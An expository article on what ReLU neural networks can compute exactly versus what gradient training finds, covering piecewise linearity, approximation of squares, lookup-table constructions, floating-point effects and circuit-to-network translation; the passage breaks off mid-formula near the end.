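# What ReLU networks can compute exactly, and what gradient training finds

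## ReLU networks and the questions asked about them

A ReLU network is a simple kind of artificial neural network, a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a number or another list. It applies a fixed sequence of steps that alternate between two kinds. An affine map multiplies the list by a matrix and adds a constant vector. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces every negative entry with zero, so ReLU(t) = max(0, t). A nonlinear step like this is called an activation function, and Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023) report in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* that ReLU became the most commonly used one.

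The entries of the matrices and vectors are the network's weights, and they determine which function the network computes. In a constructed network, a person chooses the weights, working from a proof or a program, so that the network carries out a known algorithm such as finding the largest number in a list. In a trained network, a computer adjusts the weights gradually until the network fits a set of examples. The two networks may have the same shape and still compute different functions.

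### Definition and a small example

A ReLU network with k hidden layers is the composition

f = Tₖ₊₁ ∘ ReLU ∘ Tₖ ∘ … ∘ ReLU ∘ T₁,

which one reads from right to left. Each T is an affine map, and ReLU acts on every coordinate separately. A coordinate to which ReLU applies is a hidden neuron, and the neurons between one affine map and the next form a hidden layer. The depth of the network is its number of hidden layers, the width is the largest number of neurons in any one layer, and the size is the total number of hidden neurons. Authors differ on the first of these: Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, count the output layer as well, so a network with k hidden layers has depth k + 1 in their theorems. The network is feedforward, meaning that numbers pass through it once, from input to output, with no loops.

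The maximum of two numbers makes a good first example. Zimmermann (2026), in *Two Hidden Layers Suffice*, builds on the identity max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y). If x is the larger, the ReLU term supplies the difference and the sum is x; if y is the larger, the term is zero and the sum is y. The formula for a network gives y no direct path to the output, since everything must go through a hidden neuron, but y = ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y) for every real y. So three hidden neurons are enough:

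h₁ = ReLU(x − y), h₂ = ReLU(y), h₃ = ReLU(−y), output = h₁ + h₂ − h₃.

For the input (3, 5), the neurons take the values 0, 5 and 0, and the output is 5. For (3, −2), they take the values 5, 0 and 2, and the output is 3. This network has depth 1, width 3 and size 3, and it gives the correct output for every pair of real numbers. Arora and colleagues compute the same function with four neurons, using the identity max(x, y) = (x + y)/2 + |x − y|/2. Two networks with different weights, and even different sizes, can therefore compute the same function.

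### Piecewise linear functions

A function of n real inputs is piecewise linear if finitely many polyhedra (regions with flat faces) cover the input space and the function is affine on each of them. Such a function is continuous, because neighbouring polyhedra share their boundaries and the affine pieces must agree there.

Every ReLU network computes a function of this kind. A neuron in the first hidden layer receives an affine function of the input. The points where that function equals zero form a flat surface, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. The neuron outputs zero on one side of the surface and the unchanged affine function on the other. Together, the first-layer surfaces cut the input space into finitely many polyhedra, and the whole layer acts as a single affine map inside each one. A neuron in the second layer therefore receives an affine function on each polyhedron,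 and may cut that polyhedron again along a flat surface. The same argument applies to each later layer, up to the output. Each region corresponds to one pattern of neurons that are on and off, so a network of size s has at most 2ˢ regions. *ReLU Deep Neural Networks and Linear Finite Elements* (2018) states as a lemma that, for any ReLU network, the input space can be divided into polyhedra on each of which the network is linear.

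In the network for max(x, y), the lines x = y and y = 0 cut the plane into four regions. The function itself has only two pieces, x and y, because the kinks of h₂ and h₃ along y = 0 cancel.

Conversely, Arora and colleagues proved that every piecewise linear function from n real inputs to one real output has a ReLU network that computes it exactly. With a single input, the function's graph is a chain of straight segments, and one neuron at each breakpoint can supply the change of slope there. Arora and colleagues also showed that a function with p segments needs at least p − 1 and at most p neurons in one hidden layer.

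For several inputs, they start from Wang and Sun's 2005 theorem that every piecewise linear function of n inputs is a finite sum of terms, each plus or minus the maximum of at most n + 1 affine functions. A network can compute each maximum by comparing values in pairs, keeping the larger of each pair, and repeating until one value remains. Computing these maxima in parallel and adding them with the right signs gives the whole function. This takes about log₂(n + 1) hidden layers. Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) have since reduced that number to two for every n in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*.

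The function max_n, which returns the largest of n real numbers, is important to the theory because any depth that suffices to compute the maximum of n + 1 numbers also suffices for every piecewise linear function of n inputs.

The equivalence also shows that ReLU networks cannot compute some functions on the whole real line. No ReLU network equals x² on any interval, because x² is curved on every interval. A step that jumps from 0 to 1 is also impossible because it is discontinuous. However, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) matches such a step at every integer, since it is 0 at integers up to 0 and 1 at integers from 1 on.

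### Exact representation and approximation

A network represents a target function exactly on a domain if some setting of its weights makes its output equal the target at every input in that domain. The better-known universal approximation theorem guarantees only approximation, but it covers every continuous function g on a closed and bounded domain. For any error ε greater than zero, there is a network with one hidden layer whose output stays within ε of g throughout the domain. Cybenko proved a version for S-shaped activation functions in 1989, and by 1993 Leshno and colleagues had extended it to any activation function that is not a polynomial, including ReLU.

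The theorem guarantees a network for each error tolerance, rather than one network that is exact, and a smaller tolerance may require a larger network. Sutherland's lecture notes, *Universal Approximation* (2025), give a construction whose size is easy to calculate. Suppose g is a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds M. A staircase built from about M/ε on-off threshold neurons stays within ε of g, so ten times the accuracy takes ten times as many neurons. In d dimensions, a comparable construction lays a grid with spacing δ over the domain and uses on the order of (1/δ)ᵈ ReLU neurons. With δ = 0.1 and 20 inputs, that is 10²⁰ neurons. Sutherland adds that this kind of exponential growth is unavoidable if the method has to work for arbitrary continuous functions.

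The approximation theorem guarantees nothing outside the bounded domain, whereas the three-neuron maximum is correct for all real numbers. The theorem also doesn't show how to find the weights from data. Even in a proof that gives the weights explicitly, such as Sutherland's staircase, they are computed from the values of g at chosen points. That works when constructing a network for a known g, but a training procedure has only a finite set of examples.

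### Gradient training, generalisation and distribution shift

Training begins with a set of examples, each an input paired with the desired output, and a loss function that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The training loss is the average over the examples. The weights usually start at small random values. Gradient descent computes the gradient of the training loss, which is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, and moves all the weights a short distance the opposite way:

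θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where θ stands for all the weights, L for the training loss and η for the step length. It then repeats this many times. Full-batch gradient descent uses every example at every step; stochastic gradient descent, the usual choice in practice, estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. Neither comes with a general guarantee of reaching the lowest possible loss. Sutherland points out that finding that minimum is NP-hard in general even for a single ReLU neuron with squared loss, which means that no efficient method for all cases exists unless P = NP.

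Generalisation is success on new inputs from the same source as the training examples. The standard definition assumes that a fixed probability distribution D produces both. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) states the usual criterion for functions with yes-or-no outputs, called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. It requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of examples, the learned function is wrong with probability at most ε on a fresh input from D. (This δ is a probability, unrelated to the grid spacing above.) A network can meet this criterion and still be wrong on some inputs, as long as D rarely produces them.

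Distribution shift occurs when a network is used on inputs from a different distribution than the one it was trained on. PAC guarantees assume a single fixed distribution D, so they no longer apply when the distribution changes.

A network can have zero training loss and generalise perfectly to new lists of the same kind without computing max_n. Suppose every training list is in ascending order. The largest number is then always the last, so nothing in the training data distinguishes the maximum from the last input. A network that returns its last input has zero training loss and is right on every new ascending list, but on the list 7, 2, 4 it returns 4.

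### The four questions

Someone who has an algorithm and a network, and wants to know whether the second can do the work of the first, meets four questions in roughly this order:

1. Does some setting of the weights make the network compute the algorithm exactly?
2. How many layers and neurons does that take?
3. Will gradient training on examples reach such weights?
4. Does the trained network still agree with the algorithm on inputs unlike its training data?

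The questions about existence and size are mathematical, and a proof can settle them. The other two also depend on the data, the initial weights, the step size and when training stops, so an answer for one training run may not hold for another.

Write N(θ, x) for the output of a network with weights θ on input x, and g for the target. Exact representation means that there exists a θ such that N(θ, x) = g(x) for all x. The claim about training is that one particular θ satisfies the same equation for all x, namely the θ that a given procedure returns from given examples and a given random start. The claim about training therefore implies exact representation, but the converse does not hold.

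Even when a one-neuron network can compute a target exactly, whether gradient descent finds the right weight can depend on where it starts. Suppose the network is ReLU(wx), with a single weight w, the target is ReLU(x), and all the training inputs are positive. Setting w = 1 matches the target exactly for every real x. Gradient descent from w = 0.5, with a small step size, moves steadily towards 1. From w = −1, however, the output is 0 on every training input and stays 0 when w changes slightly, so the gradient is zero and w never moves.

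Papers that contain existence proofs often make this distinction themselves. *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (2026) proves that certain networks can produce shapes with any prescribed number of holes, but states that this does not mean gradient descent can consistently reach them. *Differentiable Horn Programs* (2026), which builds a trainable system for if-then rules, calls expressivity necessary but not sufficient for learnability. In its experiments on synthetic rule sets, gradient descent ended far from the weights constructed in the proof. Distance between weights is weak evidence by itself, since the two networks for max(x, y) above also have different weights but agree on every input. The paper has stronger evidence in its finding that the trained parameters, unlike the constructed ones, did not line up with individual rules. It suggests that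 training had spread the rules across many parameters.

Parity is the standard example of a gap between what a ReLU network can compute and what gradient training finds. The parity of a chosen subset of bits in a string is 1 if the subset contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. For two bits, parity is exclusive-or (XOR), which a single perceptron (one threshold neuron) cannot compute. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026) notes that researchers still treat the extension of XOR to more bits as the classic example of a difficult function.

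Representing it is easy. Let z be the number of ones in the subset, which is a plain sum of inputs. The network needs a zigzag function of z that is 0 at 0, 1 at 1, 0 at 2 and so on. For three bits this is

ReLU(z) − 2 ReLU(z − 1) + 2 ReLU(z − 2),

and each further bit costs one more neuron, with the sign alternating. Parity of n bits thus takes one hidden layer and n neurons. The constructor, though, knows which positions are in the subset, while a training procedure has to work that out from examples, and *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) reports that full-batch gradient descent cannot do so in a polynomial number of steps for every subset.

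It is equally easy to show that a ReLU network can compute max_n exactly. When n is a power of two, a tournament of three-neuron comparisons does so with size 3(n − 1). The difficult theoretical questions are how few layers are enough, and whether a trained network has learned the maximum or a substitute, such as the last entry of a sorted list.

Knowing that a large network can represent a function often does little to help a practitioner predict whether training will find it, because the network can represent so many others. Expressivity results are most informative when they are negative, because if no weights represent a function exactly, no training procedure can find it exactly, whatever the data.

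A ReLU network with one hidden layer and no added constants cannot compute a function as simple as the median of three numbers, however many neurons it has. Each neuron computes ReLU(a·x) for some vector a. Since ReLU(t) = (t + |t|)/2, each neuron is the sum of a linear function and an even one, meaning one with the same value at x and −x. The whole network is therefore also such a sum. Flipping the sign of all three inputs flips the sign of the median, so if the network computed the median, its even part would have to be zero and the median would be linear, which it is not. A network with two hidden layers can compute the median, because the median equals the sum of the three numbers minus the largest and the smallest, and two hidden layers are enough to compute both.

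## Which inputs a claim of exactness covers

At every integer, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) matches a step function that jumps from 0 to 1, but at x = 0.5 it returns 0.5, a value the step function never takes. A claim that a network computes a function exactly therefore means little without a stated domain. The usual domains are the real numbers, strings of bits, and the finite set of numbers a computer can store. ReLU networks cannot compute several everyday operations exactly on the real numbers. They can compute every function on bit strings and machine numbers, though some functions require an enormous network.

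### Real inputs

A ReLU network's output is continuous and piecewise linear, which rules out four common operations:

- **The square.** As already noted, x² is curved on every interval.
- **The product.** Given the same number x for both inputs, a network for xy would output x², which the previous point excludes.
- **Rounding to the nearest integer.** The rounded value jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, and a continuous function cannot jump.
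- **The index of the largest entry.** As x₁ rises past x₂, the index jumps from 2 to 1. (The largest entry itself changes continuously, so max_n escapes this argument.)

Restricting the inputs to a bounded interval doesn't make the square or the product exactly computable, because both are curved everywhere. Rounding and the index of the largest input fail only near their jumps, so excluding inputs around the jumps makes exact computation possible. If no input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, then 5 ReLU(x − 0.4) − 5 ReLU(x − 0.6) rounds every number from 0 to 1 correctly. A narrower gap requires larger weights. For two integers x₁ and x₂, 1 + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 1) gives the index of the larger, with ties going to the first.

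### Approximating the square

A network can still come very close to x² on a bounded interval. The standard construction is due to Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*. It uses the triangle map

g(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2) + 2 ReLU(x − 1),

which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the second. Telgarsky had already used this map to separate deep networks from shallow ones.

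As x goes from 0 to 1, g(x) rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. Applying g again therefore produces two triangles, and each further application doubles their number. Applying g m times gives a function g_m with 2^(m−1) triangles of height 1, which equals 0 at even multiples of 1/2^m and 1 at odd multiples.

Now let f_m be the function that joins the points of the parabola at 0, 1/2^m, 2/2^m, …, 1 by straight segments. The coarsest version is f₀(x) = x. Passing from f_(m−1) to f_m adds a new point in the middle of each segment. Over a segment from a to a + h, the midpoint of the chord lies above the parabola by

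(a² + (a + h)²)/2 − (a + h/2)² = h²/4.

This height does not depend on a, so every segment needs the same correction. With h = 2^(−(m−1)), the correction is 4^(−m) at each new point and zero at each old one, with straight lines between them. That is g_m(x)/4^m, and so

f_m(x) = x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − g_m(x)/4^m.

Between neighbouring points a and b, the chord exceeds the parabola by (x − a)(b − x), which is largest at the midpoint, where it equals (b − a)²/4. Since b − a = 2^(−m), the largest error on [0, 1] is 2^(−2m−2), and each further application of g divides it by four. For m = 5, the largest error is 2^(−12) = 1/4096, or about 0.00024. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) derives the same value from the standard formula for interpolation error.

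*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) writes the network with only two neurons for each triangle map, because the third term of g is zero on [0, 1]. Each layer after the first has one more neuron to carry the running sum. For m = 5, the network has five hidden layers and 14 neurons, whereas a single hidden layer would need at least 31 neurons for the same 32 segments.

The function f₅ equals x² at every multiple of 1/32 from 0 to 1, so the 14-neuron network computes n² exactly, as 1024 f₅(n/32), for all 33 integers n from 0 to 32. Between those integers it only approximates the square. At 2.5, for example, it returns 6.5 instead of 6.25. At 64, well outside the intended range, it returns 2,560 instead of 4,096.

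Multiplication reduces to squaring through xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2. Three copies of the 14-neuron network therefore multiply any two integers from 0 to 16 exactly. For real factors with absolute value at most M, Yarotsky constructs a network whose output is within ε of the product, and exactly 0 whenever either factor is 0. For fixed M, the network's size grows only in proportion to log(1/ε).

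### Bit strings

A ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute any function on strings of n bits exactly. For three bits, the neuron ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1) outputs 1 on the string 101 and 0 on the other seven. In general, a neuron outputs 1 on a chosen string and 0 on all others if it has weight +1 where the string has a one, weight −1 where it has a zero, and an added constant of 1 − k, where k is the number of ones in the string. The network uses one such neuron for each string, multiplies its output by the function's value on that string, and adds the results.

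This direct construction needs one neuron for every string with a nonzero output, so up to 2ⁿ. For parity of 20 bits, that is 524,288 neurons. The zigzag construction needs only 20, because it uses the fact that parity depends only on the number of ones. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart, 2025) uses a known bound on circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates to get roughly 5 · 2ⁿ nonzero weights for an arbitrary function of n bits, when n is large. This is an improvement on the direct construction, which uses n + 2 weights per string, but it is still exponential in n.

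Agreement on every bit string doesn't determine what a network does elsewhere. Two exact networks for XOR are

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The two networks agree on XOR's four possible inputs. At (0.5, 0.5), one returns 0 and the other returns 1, but XOR is not defined there, so neither output is more correct.

### A lookup table on machine numbers

A computer can represent only finitely many numbers, so a function on machine numbers is also a finite table. Kratsios and colleagues use an evenly spaced grid that, for precision q, contains the multiples of 2^(−q) from −(2^(q+1) − 2^(−q)) to 2^(q+1) − 2^(−q). With q = 3, these are the 255 multiples of 1/8 from −15.875 to 15.875. With two such inputs, the grid has 255² = 65,025 points.

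Their Theorem 2 states that for every function f from grid points to grid numbers, some ReLU network with four hidden layers equals f at every grid point. The proof builds a spike at each point, a function equal to 1 there and 0 at all the others. For q = 3 and the point (a₁, a₂), the first two layers compute

s₁ = ReLU(1 − 16|x₁ − a₁|) and s₂ = ReLU(1 − 16|x₂ − a₂|),

where |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). On the grid, s₁ is 1 if x₁ = a₁ and 0 otherwise, because the nearest other value is 1/8 away; s₂ works the same way. The last two layers combine them into

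ReLU(1 − 16 ReLU(2 − s₁ − s₂)),

which is 1 if both coordinates match and 0 at every other grid point. The output layer multiplies each spike by the value of f at its point and adds them all up. Only these final multipliers depend on f, so the same 65,025 spikes serve every function on the grid.

Each spike takes eight neurons, so the spikes need about 520,000 in total if they share none. The theorem states that the spike layers have fewer than 130,050 nonzero weights and constants, twice the number of grid points, but the proof does not support that bound. The lemma used in the proof allows up to 41 for each spike with two inputs, or about 2.7 million in total. Either way, the main difficulty is that each additional input multiplies the number of grid points by 255, so ten inputs already give about 10²⁴.

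Between grid points, the network is nearly always wrong for any ordinary target. Each spike falls to zero once the distances from its grid point in the two coordinates add up to 1/256, while neighbouring grid points are 1/8 apart. If the table contains the sums x₁ + x₂, the network correctly returns 2 at (1, 1) and 2.125 at (1.125, 1), but at (1.05, 1) it returns 0 instead of 2.05. Its output is zero on more than 99.8 per cent of the square that the grid spans.

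### Rounding inside the network

The proof of Theorem 2 restricts the inputs and outputs to the grid but evaluates the network in exact arithmetic. Some intermediate values fall far outside the grid's range. With q = 3, a spike at 15.875 that receives the input −15.875 computes 1 − 16 · 31.75 = −507. Kratsios and colleagues allow the network one more unit of precision than its data, but the largest number it can represent is still only about 32. The theorem describes what a machine computes only if the machine can store such values or clip them without changing the output.

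Practical networks mostly use floating-point numbers, which lie close together near zero and far apart at large magnitudes. Rounding can break a construction that is correct in real arithmetic. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁵ − 1 cannot be stored and rounds to 2²⁵ (33,554,432), so the step network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) returns 0 instead of 1 at x = 2²⁵. *Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations* (2024) points out this kind of failure in a step built from two ReLUs and uses a different construction to recover exact results.

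Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*, prove that even when every operation rounds, a ReLU network with three hidden layers (four affine maps) can represent every function on floating-point inputs over a very wide range. For the 32-bit format, that range covers all magnitudes below 2¹²⁶. Because of rounding, (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) may give different results, and graphics processors vary in the order they use. The theorem holds for any order of addition, but the network is chosen after the order is fixed, so the same weights are not guaranteed to remain exact on hardware that adds in a different order.

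Park and colleagues also show that the result holds when the activation function is the identity, which leaves its input unchanged. In real arithmetic, such a network could compute only affine functions, however many layers it had. On a machine, rounding errors make it nonlinear. The ability of ReLU networks to represent every function on machine numbers is therefore weak evidence about ReLU in particular.

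Matching a table of outputs also barely constrains a network's gradients. Park, Park and Hwang (2026), in *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions*, construct networks that produce nearly any chosen outputs and for which standard software also computes nearly any chosen gradients with respect to the input. Those computed gradients can be zero everywhere, even if the outputs vary.

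### "No reasoning task" out of reach

Kratsios and colleagues conclude from their constructions that "no reasoning task lies beyond the reach of neural networks". Theorem 2 proves this claim if a reasoning task is a function on a finite grid and "within reach" means that suitable weights exist. A printed table with one row per input can also represent any such function, but few people would describe such a table as reasoning.

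The halting problem shows this weakness. For each n, consider the function that takes an n-bit program and returns 1 if the program eventually stops. Some network computes this function exactly, because its inputs are bit strings of fixed length. But no algorithm can produce these networks for every n, because it could then be used to decide whether any given program halts, which Turing proved no algorithm can do. We therefore learn very little from a theorem that covers this function about which problems a network could be made to solve.

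The size is a separate objection, and Kratsios and colleagues themselves call the worst-case number of parameters "wildly infeasible". They also set training aside, since they define expressive potential as what a system could do with unlimited perfect data and idealised training. The lookup table shows why that assumption matters. Suppose the spikes are fixed and gradient descent adjusts only the output multipliers. Each example at a grid point activates one spike and changes one multiplier, so after training on 60,000 of the 65,025 points, the multipliers for the other 5,025 are still at their starting values.

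An algorithm can give correct answers for inputs that a lookup table doesn't list. Kratsios and colleagues distinguish an algorithm from the function it computes, since several circuits can compute the same function. A lookup table for the maximum of two grid numbers needs 65,025 entries at q = 3 and 1,046,529 at q = 4. A three-neuron network built from max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y) also computes this maximum, stays the same size at any precision, and is correct between the grid points too. Writing the table requires knowing the maximum of every pair beforehand, while the network calculates it from the inputs.

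The stronger part of the paper is its other main theorem, which replaces each gate of a circuit with a small network, so the full network's size depends on the algorithm instead of the number of possible inputs. This supports the more modest claim that any task with a small circuit built from the gates the theorem covers also has a reasonably small exact network.

### Questions for any exactness claim

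- On which inputs does the equality hold: all real numbers, a bounded region, bit strings of one length, or a grid of stated precision?
- Does the proof use exact arithmetic inside the network, or the rounding and order of additions of a real machine?
- How does the number of neurons grow with the number of inputs and with their precision?
- Does writing down the weights require the answer for every input in advance?
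- What does the network return on inputs just outside the domain, and could such inputs occur in use?

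## Turning a circuit into a network

A lookup table needs an entry for every possible input, whereas a network built from an algorithm needs neurons only for the algorithm's steps. The usual route from algorithm to network goes through a circuit, a fixed arrangement of simple operations called gates, with no loops. Each gate takes its inputs from the circuit's own inputs or from earlier gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. The construction has four steps:

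1. Fix the length of the input and write out everything the algorithm does on inputs of that length. A loop that runs ten times becomes ten copies of its body.
2. Arrange the gates in levels, so that each gate uses only values from earlier levels.
3. Replace each gate with a small ReLU formula.
4. If a later level needs a value, add a neuron in each layer in between to carry it forward. One neuron is enough for a value that is never negative, since ReLU(x) = x for x ≥ 0.

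### Boolean gates

A Boolean gate takes bits and returns a bit. NOT is 1 − x, which needs no neuron because the next affine map can absorb it. The formulas for AND, OR and XOR all use the neuron ReLU(x + y − 1):

| x | y | AND: ReLU(x + y − 1) | OR: x + y − ReLU(x + y − 1) | XOR: x + y − 2 ReLU(x + y − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

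OR and XOR also need one more neuron, ReLU(x + y), to pass the sum x + y through the hidden layer. Each gate therefore uses at most two neurons and one layer. A circuit with n inputs, s gates and depth d becomes a network with d hidden layers and at most 2s neurons for the gates, plus at most s + n neurons per layer to carry values forward.

Binary addition shows how the gates combine. XOR adds two bits without carrying, and AND is 1 exactly when there is a carry. To add two numbers of B bits, Kratsios and colleagues replace the pair (a, b) with the bitwise XOR of a and b and the bitwise AND shifted one place to the left, and they repeat this B times. For 1 + 7 with four bits, the pairs are

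(0001, 0111) → (0110, 0010) → (0100, 0100) → (0000, 1000) → (1000, 0000),

and 1000 is binary for 8. Each round is one hidden layer with 2B neurons, so adding two 64-bit numbers takes 64 layers and 8,192 neurons. A table of all the sums would have 2¹²⁸ rows. The network drops any carry out of the leftmost place, as ordinary computer hardware does, so 15 + 1 gives 0 with four bits.

### Parity of four bits

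For four bits, of which s are ones, the zigzag formula for parity becomes

s − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) − 2 ReLU(s − 3).

The five possible sums give:

- s = 0: 0
- s = 1: 1
- s = 2: 2 − 2 = 0
- s = 3: 3 − 4 + 2 = 1
- s = 4: 4 − 6 + 4 − 2 = 0

This network has one hidden layer of four neurons, including ReLU(s), which carries the sum. Parity is XOR applied repeatedly, so a circuit of three XOR gates in two levels also computes it. Translating that circuit gate by gate gives a different network, with six neurons.

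The triangle map g from the construction for x² offers another way. Applying g to s/4 twice gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 for s = 0 to 4, and each application takes two neurons. With more bits, the differences between the three networks become large:

| Construction | 4 bits | 1,024 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Tree of XOR gates | 6 neurons, 2 layers | 2,046 neurons, 10 layers |
| Zigzag function of the sum | 4 neurons, 1 layer | 1,024 neurons, 1 layer |
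| Repeated triangle map | 4 neurons, 2 layers | 20 neurons, 10 layers |

The size of a translated circuit is therefore only an upper bound on the size of the smallest network that computes the function. No efficient method is likely to find that smallest network in general, because *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the problem is NP-hard even with two hidden layers.

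### Shortest paths by repeated minima

Circuits can also work on real numbers. Addition is an affine map, so it costs no neurons, and the minimum of two numbers is

min(x, y) = y − ReLU(y − x).

A ReLU network can compute the maximum of two numbers x and y as y + ReLU(x − y), and the minimum with a similar formula. Tropical circuits are built from addition and either minimum or maximum. They can carry out many dynamic programming algorithms, which solve a problem by combining the solutions of smaller problems.

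The Bellman–Ford algorithm, for example, finds the length of the shortest path from a starting node to every other node of a graph. For each node v, it stores d(v), the length of the shortest path found so far. In each round, it replaces every d(v) with the smallest of d(v) and the sums d(u) + w(u, v), where u is any node with an edge to v and w(u, v) is the length of that edge.

Take four nodes S, A, B and T, with S as the start and these one-way edges:

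- S to A, length 4
- S to B, length 1
- B to A, length 2
- A to T, length 1
- B to T, length 5

A ReLU network has no way to hold an infinite distance, so 100 stands for "no path yet".

| Round | S | A | B | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

In round 2, A gets min(4, 0 + 4, 1 + 2) = 3, because going through B is shorter than the direct edge. In round 3, T gets min(5, 3 + 1, 1 + 5) = 4, the length of the path S, B, A, T. After k rounds, each number below 100 is the length of the shortest path with at most k edges. If no edge length is negative, revisiting a node can't shorten a path, so three rounds are enough for four nodes.

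The network carries out the three rounds one after another. Each round makes one comparison for each of the five edges, so there are 15 comparisons in total. Comparing two non-negative numbers takes two neurons, ReLU(y) and ReLU(y − x), so the comparisons take 30 neurons. Updating A or T means comparing three numbers, which takes two layers, so the three rounds take six hidden layers. Further neurons carry forward the edge lengths and distances that later layers use. The five edge lengths are the network's inputs, so the same weights also find the shortest paths for other lengths.

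The number that stands in for infinity must be larger than any distance that can occur, or the network can return the wrong answer. If that number is 100 and every edge has length 60, the shortest path from S to T has length 120, but the network returns 100.

Bellman–Ford is easy to translate because it makes the same additions and comparisons whatever the edge lengths are. Many algorithms, including the usual ones for maximum flow, choose their next step according to the outcome of a comparison. A network can make such a choice once it has the outcome as a bit. If c is a bit and x and y lie between 0 and M, then

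ReLU(x − M(1 − c)) + ReLU(y − Mc)

equals x when c = 1 and y when c = 0. But comparing two real numbers to get c requires a step function, which no ReLU network computes exactly at every real input.

### A general theorem and its gate table

Theorem 1 of Kratsios and colleagues makes the translation systematic. They list a ReLU network for each of about 25 kinds of gate, and the theorem states that replacing every gate of a circuit with its listed network, while keeping the circuit's wiring, gives a network that computes the same function. Their networks may have connections that skip layers, so they need fewer neurons to carry values forward. Here are some of the gates, with the logical ones acting on single bits:

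| Gate | Hidden layers | Width | Nonzero parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| XOR | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Equality of two bits | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Step at a threshold, for grid inputs | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Maximum of n numbers | log₂ n, rounded up | 3n | 16n |

XOR has two layers here because Kratsios and colleagues apply a final ReLU to its output. The final ReLU changes nothing when the output is already 0 or 1, and they omit it when they build the adder.

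The table also includes multiplication. No ReLU network computes the product of two real numbers, but this multiplication works on the bits of numbers with limited precision. It adds shifted copies of one factor, rounds the result and discards any overflow. The network's depth and width both grow in proportion to q², where q is the precision of the grid of machine numbers. For q = 10, the proof gives bounds of 1,806 layers and 3,534 neurons per layer, or about 6.4 million neurons in total. A lookup table at the same precision would have about 1.8 × 10¹³ entries.

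For shortest paths, Kratsios and colleagues start from a known tropical circuit that finds the distances between all pairs of k nodes using on the order of k³ gates. Theorem 1 turns it into a network with on the order of k³ nonzero parameters. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm gives one circuit of this size. For each node j in turn, it replaces every distance D(u, v) with min(D(u, v), D(u, j) + D(j, v)), which takes a million updates for 100 nodes. A single network works for every graph with k nodes if missing edges have a very large length. The corollary covers edge lengths on the grid, but ReLU networks compute addition and minimum exactly for all real numbers, so the same construction also works for edge lengths off the grid.

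Kratsios and colleagues' other main application is to Turing machines, simple models of a computer in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a fixed table of rules. They show that a network of depth proportional to t, with on the order of t log t neurons, computes the machine's state after t steps. They also build a single network that takes the time as an additional input and returns the state at any step up to T. It contains a separate network for each step and selects the right one, using on the order of T² log T neurons in total. Both bounds leave out the dependence on the length of the machine's input, and both constructions need a limit on the number of steps set in advance.

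### One network for each input length

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on n bits is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n³. ReLU networks of polynomial size can reproduce the output of every such algorithm exactly. In T steps, a Turing machine's head can reach at most T + 1 cells of the tape. A cell's contents after the next step depend only on that cell, its two neighbours, and the head's state if the head is on one of them, so the same small circuit can compute the update for every cell. Using one copy for each cell and each step takes on the order of T² gates. If T is polynomial in n, so is T², and the resulting network has polynomial size. Pippenger and Fischer's 1979 construction, which Kratsios and colleagues use, reduces the number of gates to the order of T log T.

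The result is a family of networks, one for each input length n. The network for 100 bits has 100 inputs. It can handle shorter strings if extra input bits mark where the string ends, but a longer string needs a network with more inputs and usually more layers. An algorithm handles longer inputs by repeating its loops more times, which a feedforward network can't do because its number of layers is fixed.

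Packing a string of any length into a single number does not help. For example, no single ReLU network can return 1 for every odd non-negative integer and 0 for every even one. Its output would have to alternate between 0 and 1 forever, but a fixed network has only finitely many linear pieces, so beyond some point its output follows a single straight line and cannot keep alternating.

Computer scientists call a model non-uniform if it allows a separate device for each input length and doesn't require a common rule for building them. Kratsios and colleagues describe neural networks as "non-uniform models of computation". Networks that come from an algorithm do have such a rule, since a short program can take n and print the weights for n bits. Other families have none, as the halting problem showed, even when the networks are tiny. Suppose the nth network ignores its input and returns 1 if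 the nth program in a list of all programs halts, and 0 if it doesn't. Each network then computes a constant and needs no hidden neurons. So although polynomial-time algorithms give polynomial-size families of networks, some polynomial-size families don't come from any algorithm.

### How exact constructions fail

An exact construction may need weights that a computer cannot store. The step gate in the table is

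ReLU(1 − ReLU(−2^(q+1)(x − a))),

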